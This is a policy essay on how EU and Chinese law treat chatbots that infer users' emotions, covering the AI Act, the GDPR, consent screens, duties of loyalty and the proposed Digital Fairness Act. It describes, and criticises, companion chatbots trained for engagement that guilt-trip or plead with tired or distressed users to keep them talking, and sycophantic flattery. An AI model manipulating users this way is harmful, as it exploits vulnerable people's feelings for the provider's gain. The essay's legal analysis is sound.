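The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric data means personal data that a technical process derives from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice, gait or heartbeat. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as covering only inferences from such data, for consistency with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

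As a result, a system that infers sadness from hesitant keystrokes counts as using biometric data, while one that infers it from the sentence "I can't see the point any more" doesn't. Emotion recognition systems that the Act doesn't ban are "high-risk", which means they are permitted under stricter requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026) put a mood-tracking smartwatch in that category, even if only its wearer sees the results. According to the draft, language-based companions are not specifically high-risk, but one that is meant to infer emotion from voice or video calls could be.

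| What the system does | Treatment under the AI Act's emotion recognition rules |
|---|---|
| Infers sadness from a user's typed words | Outside the definition |
| Infers sadness from a user's typing rhythm at home | High-risk |
| Infers a customer's anger from their voice | High-risk |
| Infers an employee's anger from their voice | Prohibited |
| Infers an employee's anger from typed messages | Outside the ban |
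| Detects a driver's drowsiness from their eyes | Outside the definition |

So the ban allows the chatbot in the bedtime example to infer that its user is sad, and it allows a workplace chatbot to do the same if it reads only what an employee types. This exception is hard to justify with any of the arguments for the ban. A typed confession can reveal more than a frown, and an employee has no more power over a manager who reads their messages than over one who watches their face. The ban on inferring emotions that the EDPB and EDPS proposed in their original opinion didn't have this gap, because it didn't mention biometric data.

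Other rules still apply to typed text. The Act separately prohibits certain harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities, whatever data a system uses. Data protection law may also go further than the ban. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian data protection authority treated voice data as ordinary personal data but still objected to the emotion analysis. A regulator might reason the same way about chat messages.

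According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the EU has postponed the extra requirements to 2 December 2027, so even voice companions don't have to meet them yet. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since August 2026, but the European Commission (2026) says that giving notice doesn't by itself make the use lawful.

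### The user in danger

A chatbot can't help users in distress if it isn't allowed to infer that they are distressed. The system in the bedtime example estimated a 20% chance that its user was in real trouble. If the law had barred it from considering that possibility, it would have had to respond to someone thinking about suicide in the same way as to someone who had missed a train.

Lawmakers increasingly want chatbots to notice when users are in distress. New York and California require the operators of companion chatbots, which simulate a personal relationship with the user, to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. China requires providers to respond to extreme emotions. A broad ban on inferring emotions could conflict with these requirements. The health exception that the EDPB and EDPS proposed might resolve the conflict, but their example was of patients, not people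 using a commercial app.

Part of the conflict disappears because detecting danger doesn't always require inferring emotion. When a user writes "I want to kill myself," the system can detect the danger from the meaning of the sentence. A user who cheerfully reports taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol is in danger whatever their mood. A law could require systems to respond to statements and facts like these and still forbid them to infer feelings.

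But some people in danger only hint at it. They say that everyone would be better off without them, or they seem hopeless across several conversations without mentioning suicide. A system that waits for an explicit statement will miss some of them, and one that acts on hints will often be wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 users are in acute danger, and that a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It will flag 90 people who are in danger and 1,998 who aren't, so only about 4% of its alarms will be correct. (These numbers are invented, but any rare condition produces the same problem.)

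How much these false alarms matter depends on what the chatbot does next. If it gently asks whether the user is safe, reaching 90 people may justify nearly 2,000 unnecessary questions. If it contacts the police or adds a permanent note to the user's account, the same error rate looks much worse. Unreliable inference is therefore a reason to limit what a system does in response to an alarm, but only sometimes a reason to have no alarm.

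### Detection for safety and nothing else

European law already contains a rule of this kind. An employer may monitor stress or concentration in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals if a lapse would pose a specific danger, but may not use the data to assess their performance. The European Commission says more generally that data collected under the medical and safety exceptions "may not be used for any other purpose". The employer must also have an objective need, check whether something less intrusive would work, and limit how many people it monitors and for how long.

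Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that rights groups fear companies will abuse such exceptions to "masquerade emotion recognition products as health and safety tools". The refusal to count burnout detection as medical addresses this concern for employers. The line would be harder to draw for a companion app, whose maker could describe almost anything it does as good for the user's well-being.

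For chatbots, a safety-only rule would work best where detection leaves records that an auditor can trace, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, which are temporary notes on acute risks. A law could forbid the provider from sharing such notes with advertisers or the team that decides when to send notifications, and from using them in training that rewards longer conversations. An inspector could check who had access to the notes and which data went into training. The provider would probably need permission to use some flagged conversations to improve the detector itself, and the law would have to keep that exception from expanding.

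The rule would not work if it tried to control everything a language model notices. The model may have no separate emotion component to switch off, and its developers can't limit its reading of the user's mood to emergencies. Taken literally, a safety-only rule would also forbid "I'm sorry it was such a rough day. Sleep well", because the reply responds to the feelings of a user who is probably just tired. Few critics of emotion recognition seem to have such replies in mind. It makes more sense to prohibit particular uses, such as advertising, user retention and evaluating employees, and to let the model respond to ordinary sadness.

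Training a chatbot for engagement could circumvent even that prohibition, because it can teach the chatbot to guilt-trip users without any stored label for sadness. No data would have moved from the safety team to the marketing team, so an inspector who examined only records would find nothing wrong. To detect the manipulation, the inspector would also have to compare the chatbot's replies to distressed users with its replies to contented ones.

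## The case for notice, consent and user control

One alternative to banning emotion inference is to let adults choose a chatbot that adapts to their feelings, as long as they know about the adaptation, agree to it and can turn it off. A ban would protect people from companion chatbots that guilt-trip them, but it would also take gentle companions away from people who like them.

The argument for consent starts from privacy. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *EU law and emotion data*, point out that people often keep their feelings private and choose whom to share them with, when and in what setting. A system that secretly estimates someone's mood takes that choice away from them. Requiring consent gives it back, whereas a ban makes it for everyone.

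Notice also counters any manipulation that depends on being hidden. Guilt trips can work even when they are open, so users also need a way to stop them.

### Five separate permissions

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A single button marked "I agree to personalised conversations" would not be specific enough, because it could cover both a kind message at bedtime and a mood profile for advertisers. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga imagine a seller who notices that a customer is anxious about the price of a plane ticket and charges more. Few people who want sympathy after a bad day would also agree to have their anxiety used to raise a price.

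A provider could instead ask five questions, each with "No" as the default and with "Yes" and "No" buttons of the same size:

| Use | What the user would read | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | "May we estimate how you feel from your voice and how you type?" | The system works only from the meaning of your words |
| Tailoring | "May we change the tone, length and timing of messages to suit your mood?" | The tone stays even, and reminders come at times you set |
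| Storage | "May we keep notes on your mood for 30 days?" | The app keeps no mood notes after the chat ends |
| Advertising | "May we use your mood to choose adverts or offers?" | Adverts and prices ignore your mood |
| Training | "May we use your reactions to train future versions?" | Your chats stay out of training |

Below the questions, the provider would add: "If you seem to be in danger, we may show you sources of help whatever you choose here."

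The question of whether a system may infer a user's emotions is the hardest to word honestly, because a language model may have no separate emotion detector to switch off. The provider can still promise not to label or record the user's mood, and can instruct the model to keep an even tone. Tailoring, storage, advertising and training are therefore easier to control than inference itself.

Users must also be able to refuse without penalty. An app could punish refusal by charging more, providing worse service or asking again every evening. A companion chatbot could make users feel guilty by answering a refusal with "I thought we were close." Presenting these choices on a plain settings page, outside the conversation and not in the companion's voice, would be safer.

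Users can easily withdraw consent to tailoring and advertising, which can stop at once, and to storage, because the provider can delete the notes. Withdrawal is harder to carry out for training, because a provider can't easily remove one person's influence from a model it has already trained. Users should know this before they agree.

### Explaining a reply

Permission may not mean much months after a user gives it, so users also need a way to check what the system is doing. A "why this reply" link under the warm bedtime message could open a short notice: "You said you'd had an awful day and were going to bed. We took this to mean you were tired and a bit low, so we kept the reply short and kind. We haven't saved this guess." Buttons below the notice would let the user correct the guess or turn tailoring off.

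The notice would be misleading if it covered only the system's guess about the user's mood, because the system also uses that guess when it asks the user to stay. An honest notice for that request would have to add something like, "We trained this system to keep conversations going, and messages like this one tend to do that."

A provider shouldn't leave the model to write this explanation on its own, because the model might produce a plausible account of its reasons that has little to do with how training shaped the reply. The provider knows what it rewarded in training and can state that reliably.

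### What Article 50(3) requires

European law has required a much more limited kind of notice since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, anyone who deploys an emotion recognition system must inform the people exposed to it. The European Commission says people are increasingly exposed to such systems without knowing it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that the deployer must give this notice, meaning the organisation that decides to use the system rather than the company that built it. If a bank buys software that detects anger in customers' voices, the bank must tell its callers, even if it runs the software only on recordings after the calls have ended. The duty covers everyone exposed to the system, including children.

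The notice must come no later than the first interaction or exposure. It can be text, speech or an icon, but people must be able to notice it easily and tell it apart from other information. A line in the terms of use or buried in a menu isn't enough. The European Commission gives the example of a pop-up notice, shown before a computer game starts, that the game records the player's face to capture emotions. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

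Article 50(3) requires the deployer only to say that the system is operating. Data protection law also requires it to give reasons. Article 50(3) doesn't require the deployer to ask permission or offer an off switch, so those requirements would have to come from another law, such as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act. A caller who objects to a bank's software can hang up, but then has to find another way to reach the bank.

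Two exceptions narrow the duty further. Police and other authorities may use emotion recognition without telling people when the law permits its use for dealing with crime. The AI Act also exempts individuals from deployers' duties when they use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who used AI glasses to read a date's feelings would apparently not have to tell them.

The legal definition of emotion recognition covers only biometric data, so the typed bedtime conversation falls outside Article 50(3). Article 50(1) still requires the chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. The European Commission considers one prominent notice at the start usually enough, but periodic reminders are probably necessary where people may become attached, as with AI companions. Neither rule requires the provider to tell the user in this example that the chatbot is responding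 to their mood.

The European Commission approved the content of its transparency guidelines on 20 July 2026, but according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. The Commission apparently adopted them on 5 November, when it last updated *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page that describes them as adopted and offers them in more than 20 languages. InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026) records their publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

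### When a mood is sensitive data

The GDPR covers typed text if it relates to an identifiable person, as chats in a user's account normally do. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including data about health and sexual orientation, which Article 9 prohibits companies from processing unless an exception applies. For a consumer app, the most relevant exception is explicit consent, which means a clear statement that the user agrees to the particular use. Another exception allows processing to protect the life of someone who is incapable of consenting.

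Article 9 of the GDPR does not list emotions as sensitive data. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga conclude that coverage depends on the data used to infer the emotion. Heart rate, blood pressure and skin conductance are health data, so a wristband that uses them to infer stress falls under Article 9. Text, voices and facial expressions usually aren't covered, because the GDPR treats biometric data as sensitive only when a company uses them to identify someone. A wristband that detects mild excitement could therefore need explicit consent when a chatbot that detects despair does not. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga call this a significant gap in protection.

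The Court of Justice has narrowed the gap. Baker McKenzie lists three rulings on ordinary data that indirectly reveal something sensitive. In the first, from 2022, the court held that publishing the name of someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation, and that Article 9 therefore applies. Inside Privacy reports that the court's reasoning covers any data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". Brooks explains that under a later ruling, on the online pharmacy Lindenapotheke, data that can indirectly reveal a person's health count as health data even if the company never meant to process any.

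Using a particular app can itself reveal sensitive information. The Norwegian data protection authority examined how the advertising company Xandr handled data about users of Grindr, a dating app for gay, bi, trans and queer people. Europrivacy reports that the authority found that a person's use of Grindr was data about sexual orientation, and that Xandr needed explicit consent. By the same reasoning, an advertiser that learned that someone used a companion app for people with depression would hold health data, even if it had not seen any of their messages.

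For chatbots, only the extreme cases are clear. "I had an awful day" reveals a passing mood and is probably ordinary data. "My antidepressants have stopped working" is about health, and a stored note that a user may be suicidal very probably is too.

Some cases fall between them, such as the system's estimate of a 20% chance that the user is in distress. The UK's data protection regulator says that whether an inference counts as sensitive "depends on how certain that inference is", according to Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. A test based on certainty alone would let a company avoid Article 9 by keeping its guesses vague. But if any message that might hint at poor health were sensitive, companies would need explicit consent for almost every conversation. A workable compromise would be to treat an estimate as health data once the system records it as a sign of illness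 or acts on it as one.

Supporters of consent are asking for more than current law requires. The GDPR doesn't always require consent for the use of ordinary data. A company can sometimes rely on a contract with the user, or on its own legitimate interests if the user's rights don't outweigh them. It could therefore tailor typed replies to a user's mood without asking the five questions above, though it would still have to explain what it does with the data.

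The rules on training are also unsettled. Guidelines described in Digital Watch's *Public consultation* would require the EU's largest platforms to get separate consent before combining a user's data across their services, including for AI training. But in October 2026, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make more personal data available for AI training, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The outcome could turn the fifth question on the consent screen from a request for permission into a chance to object.

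### Whether disclosure changes anything

The simplest disclosure is a label that identifies a speaker or writer as AI, and it can have a large effect on trust. Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, had chatbots or human workers make sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled workers. When they disclosed at the start of the call that they were machines, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt and judged it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker for customers with more experience of AI, so it may well be smaller now that so many people use chatbots.

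An honest label might also make a kind reply less comforting to a user in distress. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. A label at the start of a conversation seems worth this loss of comfort, but the loss is a reason not to repeat the label after every sympathetic sentence.

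AI labels seem to do little to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments on public policies, labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human expert, or unlabeled. The arguments moved people's views by almost ten percentage points on average. More than nine in ten participants believed the label they saw, but the labels made no significant difference to how far their views shifted.

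Labels that explain a tactic look more promising, since they sharply reduced a manipulative chatbot's influence in the experiment by Smith, Eslami and colleagues. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast makes sense. Readers can see what is wrong with a message when a label says "this message is trying to make you feel guilty", but not when they learn only that a machine wrote it. However, the researchers knew the chatbot's aims and had good reason to reveal them. A company that profits from guilt trips would have to label them itself, or an outside reviewer would have to find them.

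None of these experiments tested a notice like the one in Article 50(3), which tells people that emotion recognition is operating but not what it is for. That notice seems closer to an AI label than to a warning about a tactic, so it may do little to help people resist influence. It could still help those who would rather not take part.

### Tired, distressed and attached users

Cookie banners show why consent can be an unreliable safeguard. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined consent pop-ups on 680 British websites and found that only 11.8% met the minimum requirements they drew from European law. In an experiment with 40 people, they also found that removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while showing more detailed choices on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Such large effects from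 page layout suggest that a user's agreement is weak evidence of what they want.

Supporters of consent can reply that this is an argument for regulating the layout. The law could require "no" to be as prominent as "yes" and limit how often a company may ask again, as the guidelines for large platforms would. Companies can also ask fewer questions, since an app doesn't need to ask about advertising it doesn't carry or voice analysis it never does. The European Commission accepts that people stop seeing notices that appear too often, which it calls "banner blindness", and recommends fitting notices to the context. Even so, five questions are a lot for someone who has just downloaded an app. Many people will answer them without thinking, and for those users a default of "no" matters more than the wording.

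Distress is a more serious problem for consent, because someone who opens a companion app at one in the morning after a break-up may agree to anything that keeps the conversation going. It would be wrong to ask them then for permission to store data about their feelings, but a system can detect that it is a bad time only by inferring that they are distressed.

A provider can avoid this circle with rules that don't depend on the user's mood. It could ask for consent during set-up, never in the middle of a conversation, and ask again in the daytime a week later before keeping anything permanently. Users could also set limits in advance, such as no messages after eleven at night that ask them to stay. A choice made on a calm afternoon deserves more weight than one the same person makes at one in the morning. But many people download a companion app because they are unhappy, and they may be no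 calmer during set-up than in later conversations.

Notice may not protect users from becoming attached to an AI system. In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew that it was only a program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. More recently, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, analysed 582 posts from an online forum for users of the companion chatbot Replika. Some of these users had become emotionally dependent on it and felt that it had needs they had to look after. People who post about such problems aren't typical, so the posts can't show how common dependence is, but they do show that it can develop in people who know their companion is software.

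These users already know the chatbot is a machine, so reminding them doesn't correct a false belief. Notices about its tactics are more relevant, because someone can know that Replika is software without knowing why it said it would be lonely. A switch that turns off the chatbot's affection could also help, since it works whatever the user believes. But a person who feels responsible for the chatbot's feelings may feel that using the switch is cruel, and leave the affection on.

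Some adults may enjoy a companion character who sulks when they leave, much as people enjoy sad films, and could ask for one with full knowledge of how it works. If consent counts for anything, they should be able to consent to this. The provider would still need to let them end the conversation at any moment, using a button that stays in the same place and works without another plea to stay.

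## The case for a duty to serve the user's interests

Users facing a consent screen have to predict what a company might do with its guesses about their feelings. The company is in a much better position to know, because it runs the experiments and sees which messages keep people talking. Some legal scholars and campaigners would therefore regulate the adaptation's purpose and its effects on people, whatever the user has agreed to. On this view, a system could send a kind good-night message without asking permission, but it could not use guilt to keep a tired person awake for the company's benefit, even if the user had consented.

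### Borrowing from doctors and lawyers

A duty of loyalty requires a provider to act in the user's interests when they conflict with its own. Doctors and lawyers already owe this duty to their patients and clients. They are fiduciaries, people whom the law holds to a higher standard because others have to trust them. A patient, for example, tells a doctor embarrassing things, usually can't judge the treatment, and would be easy to exploit.

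In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position, because they know a great deal about users who know little about them and rely on them anyway. Balkin proposed duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though weaker ones than a doctor's, since people expect an online service to make some money from their data. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), applied the duty of loyalty to product design as well as data handling. This matters for chatbots because one can learn to guilt-trip people without ever misusing a stored record.

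The argument also applies to emotion-adaptive systems. People who talk to a chatbot every night reveal when they are most vulnerable, often without meaning to. The provider can learn which replies influence them at those times, and they can't see what it has learned or negotiate how it uses that knowledge. So it shouldn't use that knowledge to make money at their expense. Most people would object if a therapist waited for a patient to cry before suggesting extra sessions, even if the patient had signed a consent form.

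In *Digital Fairness Act*, a policy brief on digital services in general, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) trace manipulative and addictive design to business models that depend on engagement. They argue that companies' advantages in power and information make such design easier. If they are right, better consent screens would not change the business models behind the problem.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders and can't also serve users when the two groups' interests conflict. A statute could address this by ranking the duties, because directors may not break the law to please shareholders. It is harder to answer their other point, that a company selling its users' attention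 has a constant conflict of interest, while a doctor has only occasional ones. A company that took loyalty seriously might have to change how its companion app makes money, and even a flat subscription would still give it an incentive to seek renewals.

### Who decides what is good for the user

In the bedtime example, the user has said they want to sleep. It is harder to know what loyalty requires when a user writes at one in the morning, "Keep talking to me." They may be avoiding sleep they badly need, or they may have just had terrible news.

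The provider is a poor judge of the user's interests because it earns money from late-night chats and so has a reason to believe they do people good. Governments have agendas too. China's rules for AI companions prohibit emotional manipulation in the same article that prohibits "historical nihilism" and content that violates socialist core values. People who want the state to protect users from manipulative chatbots may not want it to decide what else is bad for users.

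For adults, the best starting point for judging users' interests is what they say they want, preferably when they are calm. If a user has asked to stop at eleven, the system could remind them once at that time, "You wanted to finish about now. Shall we?" If they say no, the system should carry on, as long as it didn't cause the change of mind.

The duty restricts the company, not the user, which answers part of the charge of paternalism, the complaint that the law would override adults' choices for their own good. People can still stay up talking to a chatbot that is forbidden to plead with them. The duty can work as a rule about conflicts of interest, without any theory of how people should live. The charge has more force when the duty would require withholding something the user asked for, such as a fourth hour of conversation or lavish praise for a weak business plan. Praise is the harder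 case, because a user who asks "Is this any good?" may want both an honest answer and a pleasant one.

Some adults deliberately choose a companion that sulks when they leave. Letting users waive the duty with one click would make it no stronger than consent, but forbidding any waiver would outlaw a game that some of them enjoy. American lawyers' professional rules offer a compromise. A client can give informed consent to a particular conflict of interest, but some conflicts are too serious to waive. A similar rule could let users choose a sulking character but forbid the company to use the sulking to sell upgrades to people in distress.

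### Three laws that go part of the way

The three legal texts below each prohibit certain kinds of disloyalty, but none creates a general duty of loyalty. They differ a good deal in how much someone has to prove.

| Element | EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) and (b) | China's Interim Measures | EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Has applied since February 2025 | In force since 15 July 2026 | Proposed on 11 November 2026 |
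| Scope | AI systems of any kind | AI services that simulate a person and offer ongoing emotional interaction | Businesses dealing with consumers, online or offline |
| Forbidden conduct | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques; exploiting certain vulnerabilities | Excessive catering, inducing dependence, emotional manipulation | Online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Harm to users' rights, interests or relationships | No separate proof of significant harm |
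| Recognised vulnerability | Age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation | Protects all users, with extra duties for minors and the elderly | Disability, age, credulity, or a grave misfortune or circumstance |
| Leaving | No specific rule | Provider must stop promptly when asked | Off switch for addictive features |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) | 6% of worldwide turnover in large cross-border cases |

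China's measures have the narrowest scope. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants and education, unless these involve ongoing emotional interaction. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that a product can easily cross that boundary, as when a writing assistant becomes a confidant or a study bot becomes a friend.

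### How much harm it takes

A violation is hardest to prove under the AI Act. Under Article 5(1)(a), someone must show that a system used a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must also "materially distort" behaviour, meaning that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5(1)(b), on vulnerability, requires material distortion and significant harm but not a manipulative technique.

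In the invented figures from the bedtime example, the chatbot's plea that it will be lonely keeps a tired user for ten minutes, where the warm reply would have kept them for one. The user has made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, but few people would call nine minutes of lost sleep a significant harm. Nine minutes every night for a year comes to about 55 hours. The AI Act's explanatory text counts harm that accumulates over time, so a regulator could bring a case about the whole year. The regulator would still have to show that the pleas caused the late nights, since the user might have stayed up anyway.

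The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices make the test somewhat more practical. They list factors for regulators to consider: how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. They also recognize that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. This matters for chatbots trained for engagement, which the word "purposefully" might otherwise exclude.

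The AI Act's ban on manipulation depends heavily on whether the result is harmful. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and they suffer some discomfort as they quit. The Commission doesn't regard this as significant harm, because the discomfort is temporary and the benefit to their health outweighs it. The ban therefore doesn't apply to the chatbot, although philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence would still call it manipulative.

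Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, observes that Article 5(1) was not designed for relationships between people and chatbots. It applies more easily to a single bad decision, such as a ruinous purchase, than to a slow withdrawal from friends.

China's Article 8 addresses that withdrawal. It forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, or damaging users' real relationships. A separate rule in the article forbids using emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests. Neither rule requires the harm to be significant. "Excessive catering" also seems to cover sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Neither EU text mentions sycophancy by name.

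The wording leaves a lot to the regulator. Latham & Watkins join the parts of the rule on catering with "and", which could mean that a provider breaks the rule only if someone's relationships suffer. Just Security reads them as alternatives, so inducing dependence would be enough to break it. On either reading, someone has to decide when catering becomes excessive. Providers must assess their services' safety before launch and again when they reach a million registered users, but according to Just Security, the assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence.

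The Digital Fairness Act would require the least proof. It would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices, which, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), predates the attention economy. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", whatever the company's business model. Existing EU law has a similar ban, but it covers only online platforms and has large exceptions.

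*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that Article 3(3) of the proposal treats the choice to go on using a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could therefore cover a guilt trip that takes the user's time but no money. The nine minutes would count without anyone having to show how they affected the user's health.

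It is less clear whether "interface" covers a sentence that a model writes on the spot. Lawmakers probably had buttons and menus in mind when they chose the word. The proposal's blacklist of ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances raises the same question. A leaked draft described in Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向"成瘾设计"开刀* (2026) listed making refusal look like the wrong choice, repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision, and inventing notifications that someone has contacted them. A companion that twice begs the user to stay after they say good night comes very close to the second practice, but a single plea might not count.

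### Whose weakness counts

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act protects people whose vulnerability comes from their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Severe depression may count as a disability, but a passing low mood does not, even though emotion-adaptive systems are good at detecting one.

The Digital Fairness Act would go further. Article 5(3) would recognise vulnerability that results from "any specific misfortune or circumstance", as long as it is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Sibony and colleagues welcome this as an acknowledgement that vulnerability doesn't depend only on belonging to a category. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, is less satisfied. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, she argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.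 Both have a point, since the proposal accepts many more kinds of vulnerability but still covers only serious cases. A user whose mother has just died would probably qualify and one who had a rough day at work probably wouldn't, although the same plea might work on both.

The proposal's rules on advertising are weaker still. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's own impact assessment included a ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. Article 12 omits that ban and prohibits targeting only when the company is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses sensitive data as the GDPR defines them. Emotions aren't on the GDPR's list, so a companion app could apparently infer from typed messages that an adult is lonely and advertise a premium "partner" to them, unless the inference amounted to health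 data.

Oddly, the same adult would have more protection against a high price than against the advert. Article 13 would forbid personalised prices likely to harm consumers the company knows are vulnerable. Companies wouldn't have to collect extra data to find out who is vulnerable, which is sensible for an ordinary shop, but the company behind a companion app may already know.

The proposal keeps the existing general rules against unfair and aggressive practices, so a regulator could still challenge the premium-partner advert but would have to argue the individual case, work that the new specific bans are meant to save. Before the Commission published its proposal, EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) had recommended a general duty of fairness and a legal presumption that addictive design is unfair when it uses emotional profiling. Under that presumption, the company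 would have to explain why it had been tracking people's loneliness.

China's rules are also based on the user's state, but they require the provider to act on it. When a user shows extreme emotions, the provider must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user's life appears to be at risk, the provider must intervene and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. Under these rules, loyalty requires the provider to infer users' emotions. The duty to contact a relative is risky because most alarms for a rare danger are false, and some relatives are the cause of the user's distress.

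### Leaving and switching off

China's Article 19 comes closest to a rule written for the bedtime example. It requires providers to give users convenient ways to leave, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. Once a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and, as Latham & Watkins put it, "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction". If "I'm going to bed" counts as a request to leave, then "Already? I'll be lonely without you" would very likely break the rule. The rule doesn't require proof that the message was manipulative, that the user was vulnerable or that any harm followed.

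Article 18 adds reminders, but accounts differ on who must receive them. Latham & Watkins describes a reminder after every two consecutive hours of use for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. Just Security says that two hours of continuous use must trigger a break reminder for everyone, with a separate warning when the provider detects overdependence. A provider can remind everyone just by tracking time, but to remind only dependent users it must identify them, which gives it an incentive not to look for them carefully.

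Article 17 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would instead let adults turn off features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has used an app. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and a recent one on children's online safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Eastmoney, the leaked draft also covered AI systems that simulate a relationship to keep users interacting, so a user could presumably keep an AI companion but turn off its attempts to prolong the interaction.

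Domínguez de Olazábal asks why features that cling to users should be on by default. The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Yet in its consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted the features to be opt-in. She expects people to find off switches as tiresome as cookie banners, and companies to use that irritation as an argument for weakening the law. She also worries that companies will use an off switch as a defence against a charge of manipulation, and wants the law to rule this out.

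The Commission answers that many adults like these features. *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the example of streaks for exercise and language learning, and said the option to turn them off must be very visible. This answer is a reasonable defence of streaks, which help some people do what they have already decided to do. It works less well for a companion that pleads with users at bedtime, because the pleading opposes what the user has just decided. Streaks could stay on by default and pleas could be off by default, and adults who enjoy being missed could turn the pleas on.

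ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, rejects the whole category of "addictive" features. It says the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use leaves open whether books and television are addictive too. This is a fair objection to the word "addictive," but a duty of loyalty doesn't depend on a diagnosis. It can treat use as excessive when it goes beyond what the user intended, as when a conversation continues after the user has said good night.

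### Whether anyone will enforce it

China's fines are tiny for a large company. The regulators' stronger power is to suspend a service or have app stores remove it, and the country's biggest platforms closed their custom persona services around the date the measures took effect. European fines are large enough to matter to such a company, but the Digital Fairness Act still needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states. According to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026), a companion proposal would let the Commission investigate large-scale cases and impose the fines. The new rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

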